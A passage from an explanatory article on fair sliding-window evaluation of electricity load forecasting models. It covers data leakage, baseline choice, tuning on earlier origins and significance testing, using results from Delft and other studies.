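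A model that never saw a home's meter might still have trained on weather or regional demand from the same months. Neither a list nor a recent publication date rules out this subtler leak. The model could have learned that a particular December turned cold, much as a model trained on 2020 data could have learned about the lockdowns. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* raises this possibility but doesn't measure it. The Erbil results show no sign of it, since Chronos-2 missed the cold week, as every other method did.

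The only complete protection is to test a model on readings taken after its training ended. TS-Arena, a live forecasting platform that Obermeier and colleagues recommend for future tests, does this by collecting each forecast before the readings exist.

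## How to run a fair sliding-window comparison

A live test like TS-Arena rules out most data leakage, but it takes months. Most comparisons use existing readings, so the researcher has to make sure that each forecast uses only information that was available when the forecast would have been made. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2026) does most of this well. It compared 11 configurations on the hourly electricity use of a university building in Delft over 57 test days in February and March 2024. The pretrained model TimesFM 3.0, with calendar and weather inputs, had the lowest MAE, 19.97 kWh. The weekly copy had an MAE of 35.27 kWh, so TimesFM's relative error was 0.57.

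### Start from the decision and the data delay

The decision a forecast supports determines when the forecast must be ready and how far ahead it must reach. A building manager who sets tomorrow's ventilation schedule tonight needs 24 hourly values by midnight. Vasulkar and colleagues therefore issue each forecast at 23:00 UTC, which is midnight in Delft in winter. A manager who goes home at five can't use that forecast until the next morning. Hewamalage and colleagues give a similar example of a day-ahead model that can't run until midnight because it uses the current day's full totals, which makes it a same-day model for anyone who works office hours.

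Readings can also arrive late. If they take d hours to arrive, a copy with a cycle of m hours has to be

ŷ(t+h) = y(t + h − m × ⌈(h + d)/m⌉)

If today's readings arrive tomorrow, d is 24. For every hour of tomorrow, (h + 24)/24 then rounds up to 2, so the daily copy must use readings from 48 hours earlier. The weekly copy doesn't change, because h + d is at most 48, less than the 168 hours in a week. An early deadline has a similar effect even when readings arrive instantly. A forecast issued at 9 a.m. for the next calendar day covers the 16th to the 39th hour ahead, so the daily copy uses today's readings for the hours up to 9 a.m. and yesterday's for the rest.

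The delay also applies to the models' inputs. Vasulkar and colleagues removed three inputs that nobody would have had in time: the number of people in the building, the running total of room bookings, and the electricity use one hour earlier, which is known only when forecasting the first of the 24 hours. They kept opening hours and exam weeks, assuming the university had published them in advance. They also assumed meter readings arrive immediately. With a day's delay, their regression models would lose the reading from 24 hours earlier.

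### Run several baselines

Copies and averages take almost no computation, so there is little reason to run only one. A reasonable minimum is the last value, the daily copy, the weekly copy and an average of the same hour over several days. For an office, the average should keep working days and weekends separate.

A weak baseline can make a model look much better than a strong one would. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) includes results for 370 Portuguese electricity meters. On these meters, the last-value forecast has 2.05 times the error of the seasonal copy, while Chronos-2, the best of three pretrained models, has 0.68 times. Chronos-2's error is therefore 32 per cent lower than the seasonal copy's, but 67 per cent lower than the last-value forecast's. A model that only matched the seasonal copy would appear to halve the error if it were compared with the last-value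 forecast.

The gap is even wider for readings taken several times a day. Two of the eight electricity tasks use daily or weekly readings, for which Haugland and colleagues set the cycle to a single step. This makes the seasonal copy identical to the last-value forecast, so the ratio for those two tasks is 1. Since 2.05 is the geometric mean over all eight tasks, the mean for the other six must be 2.05^(8/6), or about 2.6.

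Even the 0.68 may be too favorable, because the seasonal copy in those six tasks repeats the previous day, at horizons of up to 30 days, and a weekly copy might do better for customers who close at weekends. Developers also trained an earlier version of Chronos on these same meters. Haugland and colleagues found no recorded overlap between the models' training data and their six industrial sources, but those sources don't include the electricity meters.

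You can't always tell from a baseline's name which reading it copies. For a microgrid with readings every ten seconds, one day has 8,640 steps, but Haugland and colleagues give the models at most 4,096. They therefore set the cycle to one step there too, so the "seasonal" baseline repeats the last reading.

Autocorrelation can suggest, before any test, whether the daily or weekly copy will do better. In Delft, it is 0.687 at 24 hours and 0.788 at 168 hours, and the hourly readings have a standard deviation of 76.9 kWh. A copy's expected RMSE is the standard deviation times √(2 × (1 − autocorrelation)), which gives 76.9 × √(2 × 0.212) = 50.0 kWh for the weekly copy and 60.8 kWh for the daily copy. The weekly copy's actual RMSE was 49.0 kWh over 566 days, and the daily copy's was 60.5 kWh over the 57 test days. In a real comparison, the researcher should calculate the autocorrelation from data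 collected before the test period.

The Delft study doesn't include an average of past weeks among its baselines. If the noise is independent from week to week, averaging can't bring the RMSE below 0.707 times the RMSE of copying the previous week. TimesFM 3.0 with extra inputs has a ratio of 0.57, so averaging alone is unlikely to explain its lead. Ridge regression with 30 inputs has a ratio of 0.71, and an average over many weeks might have come close to that.

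### Choose the window, the stride and the refitting schedule

*Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) recommends rolling the forecast origin, refitting the coefficients and using several test periods when there is only one series to test on. Machine learning researchers more often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn, using a model fitted on all the others, including later ones.

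Whether this does harm depends on the series. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six ways of estimating a model's accuracy. They found no practical damage from the theoretical flaws of cross-validation, and it led to a more robust choice of model. They recommend a version that keeps neighbouring readings together in blocks. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argue on theoretical grounds that even ordinary cross-validation can be valid for the way machine learning models usually forecast.

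*Evaluating time series forecasting models* used 174 real series and supports the blocked version only for stationary ones. When a series changed its behaviour over time, testing on later data gave the most accurate estimates. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) cites evidence that such tests work best when repeated over several randomly chosen periods. Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in the 174-series study could not handle changing levels, which may have affected the outcome. Testing on later data is still the safer choice for home energy use, which changes with the seasons. It also measures how well the method would have worked last year, which is what a user wants to know.

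If a home has 365 days of hourly readings and the test uses a 56-day training window with a horizon and stride of one day, the first origin is at the end of day 56 and the last is at the end of day 364. That gives 365 − 56 = 309 origins and 309 × 24 = 7,416 hourly forecasts. If the readings arrived a day late, there would be 308 origins.

A window of 56 days contains eight of each weekday. If the model's inputs include the reading from a week earlier, the first seven days can only supply inputs, which leaves 49 training examples for each hour of the day. By the formula used for the Turkish gas regression, a regression with eight inputs then has an RMSE about 11 per cent higher than if its weights were known exactly. A longer window would reduce this extra error but include more data from the previous season. The researcher can choose between them by testing a few lengths, and an expanding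 window, on the earlier origins. When the record is short, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest letting the window expand at first and slide later. Here, expanding from 28 days to 56 would add 28 origins.

A stride of one day tests every weekday about equally, while a stride of seven days would start every forecast on the same weekday, as in Erbil. But if every forecast starts at midnight, the third hour ahead is always 2 to 3 a.m., so the test can't separate the effect of the horizon from that of the time of day. This doesn't matter if the real forecasts will always start at midnight too.

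Refitting at all 309 origins is quick for some models and slow for others. In Delft, the median fit took 0.84 seconds for XGBoost and 99 seconds for an LSTM, so 309 fits would take about four minutes for XGBoost and eight and a half hours for the LSTM. The Delft windows are a year long, so fitting on 56-day windows should be quicker. Refitting every four weeks would need only 12 fits. The best schedule is the one the user would follow in practice, as long as every model receives the latest available readings at each origin.

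### Tune on earlier origins only

The researcher should use forecasts from before the test period to choose the window length, the model's settings and the best baseline. In the 365-day example, the first 99 origins can be used for tuning and the last 210, exactly 30 weeks, for the test.

| Origin (end of day) | Training window | Day forecast | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | Days 1–56 | 57 | First tuning forecast |
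| 154 | Days 99–154 | 155 | Last tuning forecast |
| 155 | Days 100–155 | 156 | First test forecast |
| 364 | Days 309–364 | 365 | Last test forecast |

Windows shorter than 56 days can compete on the same tuning days by using only the latest part of each window.

If the record begins on 1 January, this test runs from June to December, with settings chosen in spring. As in London, omitting the other seasons could determine the result. The researcher can reduce the problem by choosing the settings again each month, using all the errors observed so far. If the initial choice uses 28 origins, the other 281 could count as test days.

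Vasulkar and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings for XGBoost and 72 for the LSTM on the 90 days before the test, then fixed the settings. This is good practice, but a reader who picks the winner from the test scores can still misinterpret the results. The table shows the RMSE in kWh for three leading configurations.

| | 90 tuning days | 57 test days |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0, past use only | 28.64 | 32.45 |
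| XGBoost | 28.76 | 31.11 |
| TimesFM 3.0 with extra inputs | 28.90 | 30.26 |

The three models rank in the reverse order on the test days compared with the tuning days. A manager choosing among them from the tuning results in early February would have picked the version of TimesFM that uses only past consumption, and got an RMSE of 32.45 kWh instead of 30.26. The differences on the tuning days were tiny, so the manager could just as well have chosen by cost or convenience.

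### Block the leaks

Scaling can easily leak information. If a researcher divides a whole year of readings by its highest value before cutting it into windows, a model fitted in June uses information about the peak in December. Smoothing the whole series is worse, because a centred average mixes later readings into earlier ones. Vasulkar and colleagues avoid leakage by estimating the scale and the gap-filling values from each origin's own history.

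Filling gaps can leak future information into a naive forecast too. Suppose a meter records 0.4 kWh between 9 and 10 p.m., fails for four hours, and records 2.4 kWh between 2 and 3 a.m. Filling the gap with a straight line puts 1.2 kWh in the hour before midnight. A last-value forecast issued at midnight would then copy 1.2 kWh, although the latest real reading was 0.4 and the 2.4 had not been recorded yet. The forecast should copy the last real reading, and the test should leave out the four missing hours because they have no real readings to score against.

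The effect of using recorded weather instead of forecasts is harder to judge. The main Delft comparison used observations from Rotterdam Airport for the days being forecast. When Vasulkar and colleagues reran TimesFM 3.0 with archived weather forecasts, its MAE rose by only 0.17 kWh, or 0.85 per cent. But the archive doesn't record when each forecast became available, so some may have been more recent than those a real user would have had. Weather data also made little difference to the model's accuracy, since all 30 extra inputs together lowered its MAE by just 0.04 kWh. The result therefore doesn't justify using recorded temperatures to test forecasts for a gas-heated home.

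Overlapping training examples cause a less obvious leak. Two examples that start an hour apart, each with 168 hours of input and 24 hours of target, share 167 input hours and 23 target hours. For many models, researchers hold back some examples to decide when to stop training. If they pick these at random, nearly identical examples remain in the training set, so the errors on the held-back examples look too small and the model trains for too long. Holding back the most recent part of the window works better. Vasulkar and colleagues use the last 14 days for XGBoost and the last tenth of the sequences for the LSTM. Dropping the 23 examples whose targets straddle the boundary removes the remaining target overlap.

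When one model learns from many homes, the training data for every home must stop at the same date. Otherwise the model can learn about a cold week from one home's data and use that to forecast the same week for another home. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about this problem for shocks like COVID-19, which affect every series at once.

Hewamalage and colleagues also note that people outside a project can rarely verify that a rolling test is free of leaks. The person running the test can check by picking an origin, replacing every later meter reading with an absurd value such as 9,999 kWh, and rerunning the forecast with the same random seed. If the forecast changes, data from after the origin is leaking into it. The same check works for weather observations.

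### Score the same points and break down the result

Every method has to forecast the same hours of the same days in the same homes. Neupane's code confirms this before it calculates any score. If one model fails on some days, the researcher should drop those days for every method or substitute a fallback such as the weekly copy, as a user probably would.

Rules for excluding data can also favour one forecasting method over another. In most of their oil-well tasks, Haugland and colleagues drop a stretch of data if the sensor readings barely change just before and during the forecast period. A last-value forecast is nearly perfect in such stretches, so dropping them makes that baseline look worse. Dropping the days when a family is away would have the same effect in a household test.

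The pseudocode combines the steps for the 365-day example. Each forecast covers the 24 hours of the next day, and D is the data delay in whole days.

```
W = 56                      # longest training window, in days
D = 0                       # data delay, in days
first_test_origin = 155

for t from W + D to 364:                    # origin: end of day t
    target = day t + 1
    known  = readings up to the end of day t - D

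    save last value   : last real reading in known, 24 times
    save daily copy   : day t - D
    save weekly copy  : day t - 6           # needs D of 6 or less
    save average      : hourly mean of days t - D - 6 to t - D

    for each candidate setting c:
        if a refit is due:
            window = last c.length days of known
            fit scaling and gap filling on window
            fit model c on window
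        save forecast of model c, using the latest known readings

remove hours with no real reading, for every method
tuning = origins before first_test_origin
test   = origins from first_test_origin onwards

model    = candidate with the lowest MAE on tuning
baseline = copy or average with the lowest MAE on tuning

for each t in test:
    diff[t] = MAE of model on day t+1 - MAE of baseline on day t+1

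report MAE of model / MAE of baseline on test,
       overall and by horizon, season and home
report mean of diff, with an interval from resampled weeks
```

One overall ratio can hide large differences. The next table shows each method's MAE in Delft divided by the weekly copy's MAE on the same days. The test had 34 working days, 12 weekend days and 11 holidays.

| | All days | Working days | Weekends and holidays |
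|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 with extra inputs | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| TimesFM 3.0, past use only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| XGBoost | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Prophet with extra inputs | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Ridge regression | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Daily copy | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

TimesFM 3.0 looks equally accurate overall with and without the extra inputs, but they make it worse on working days and much better on holidays, when its MAE falls from 34.4 to 24.8 kWh. The LSTM hardly beats the weekly copy on ordinary working days, although it takes the longest to fit.

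Pooling errors in kWh across several homes gives most weight to the heaviest users. Suppose the model's MAE is 10 kWh in a large home where the copy's is 8, and 1 kWh in a small home where the copy's is 2. The model seems to lose on the pooled ratio, which is 11/10 = 1.10, but seems to win on the geometric mean of the two homes' ratios, 1.25 and 0.5, which is 0.79. A supplier buying for both homes should look at the pooled figure, while a company selling forecasts to individual households should look at the ratios. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that one near-perfect score can pull a geometric mean towards zero, so the number of homes in which the model lost is worth reporting too.

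### Decide whether the difference could be luck

Both methods find the same days difficult, so it's better to compare them day by day than to compare two averages. For each test day, subtract the baseline's MAE from the model's. Let d̄ be the mean of these n differences. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two sets of forecasts, divides d̄ by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_K)

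γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences, γₖ is their covariance k days apart, and K is the lag beyond which this covariance is negligible. If the two methods were equally accurate, a large sample would give a value beyond ±1.96 about 5 per cent of the time.

The covariances matter because a cold spell or a holiday can favour the same method for several days running. If the differences have an autocorrelation of ρ from one day to the next, and it fades as ρ², ρ³ and so on, then n days carry about as much information as

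n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent days. With 57 days and ρ = 0.3, that is 57 × 0.7/1.3, or about 31. The standard error is then 36 per cent larger than it would be for independent days.

Vasulkar and colleagues estimated their uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 57 days at random from the 57 test days, allowing repeats, and calculated the mean difference, repeating the process 10,000 times. This keeps each day's 24 hours together but loses the order of the days, so it ignores dependence between them, as they acknowledge. They don't report the autocorrelation of the differences, so the last column shows what would happen if it were 0.3. All figures are in kWh, and a positive difference means that XGBoost was more accurate.

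| Compared with XGBoost | Mean difference | 95% interval, independent days | 95% interval, autocorrelation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly copy | 12.82 | 8.4 to 17.7 | 6.8 to 19.5 |
| Prophet with extra inputs | 2.46 | 0.4 to 4.6 | −0.3 to 5.4 |
| TimesFM 3.0 with extra inputs | −2.48 | −5.1 to 0.1 | −6.1 to 1.1 |

XGBoost's lead over the weekly copy holds either way. Its lead over Prophet would no longer be clear, and its comparison with TimesFM was already inconclusive.

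Resampling blocks of consecutive days corrects most of this. In the 365-day example, the researcher draws 30 seven-day blocks from the 210 test days, joins them, takes the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the means gives the interval. With an autocorrelation of 0.3, the interval is about 5 per cent too narrow with seven-day blocks and 27 per cent too narrow with single days. Longer blocks capture more of the dependence between days, but a short test contains few of them.

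Detecting a small gain requires a long test. Say the copy's MAE is 0.30 kWh, the model's is 0.27, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 kWh and an autocorrelation of 0.3. The 210 test days are then equivalent to about 113 independent days, and the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from 0.002 to 0.058 kWh. With only 57 test days, it would run from −0.02 to 0.08 kWh, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the 10 per cent improvement was real.

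Adding homes helps less than it seems to, because they share the same weather and holidays. If the differences of any two homes have a correlation of c on the same day, N homes carry the information of

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent homes. For 38 homes and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 8. A thousand homes would be worth about 10. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole weeks and keep every home's results for those weeks together. To generalise to other homes as well as other weeks, the researcher should also draw the homes at random.

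Testing many models makes it more likely that one will beat the baseline by chance. If ten models were all exactly as accurate as the baseline, and the tests were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one looked significantly different at the 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.5 per cent. Naming one main comparison in advance, for example between the model and baseline that did best in tuning, and treating the rest as exploratory is simpler.

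### The case for a single split

A single split is much less work because the model is fitted only once, at one origin. For an LSTM that takes 99 seconds to fit, that means 99 seconds instead of eight and a half hours. Tuning time grows even faster, since refitting 72 settings on each of 90 days would take about a week at that speed. A single split is also easier to explain and needs less code where a data leak could go unnoticed. Organisers of forecasting competitions like it because they can keep the test data secret.

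The saving comes almost entirely from fitting once, though, and a model fitted once can still forecast every day. In the 365-day example, the researcher could fit the model at the end of day 155, leave its weights alone, and give it the latest readings at each of the 210 test origins. That takes one fit and yields 210 daily differences. It's a fair test for a user who would never refit the model, but it may underrate a model that would be refitted every month. Eight fits, one every four weeks, would show whether refitting makes much difference.

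Rolling the origin doesn't help if all the test days come from one unusual season, but the Delft results are somewhat reassuring on this point. Vasulkar and colleagues also ran TimesFM 3.0 and the weekly copy over 566 days, including the 57 test days. On the other 509 days, the copy's MAE works out at 28.5 kWh, compared with 35.3 in the test. The test period was therefore about a quarter harder than the rest, yet the relative error was 0.57 in both. This is only one building, and the researchers had chosen the model's settings on 90 of those 509 days, so the ratio may be less stable elsewhere. Because a weekly copy needs no fitting, anyone who can run only a short test of their model can still run the copy over the whole record to see whether the test period was unusually easy or hard.
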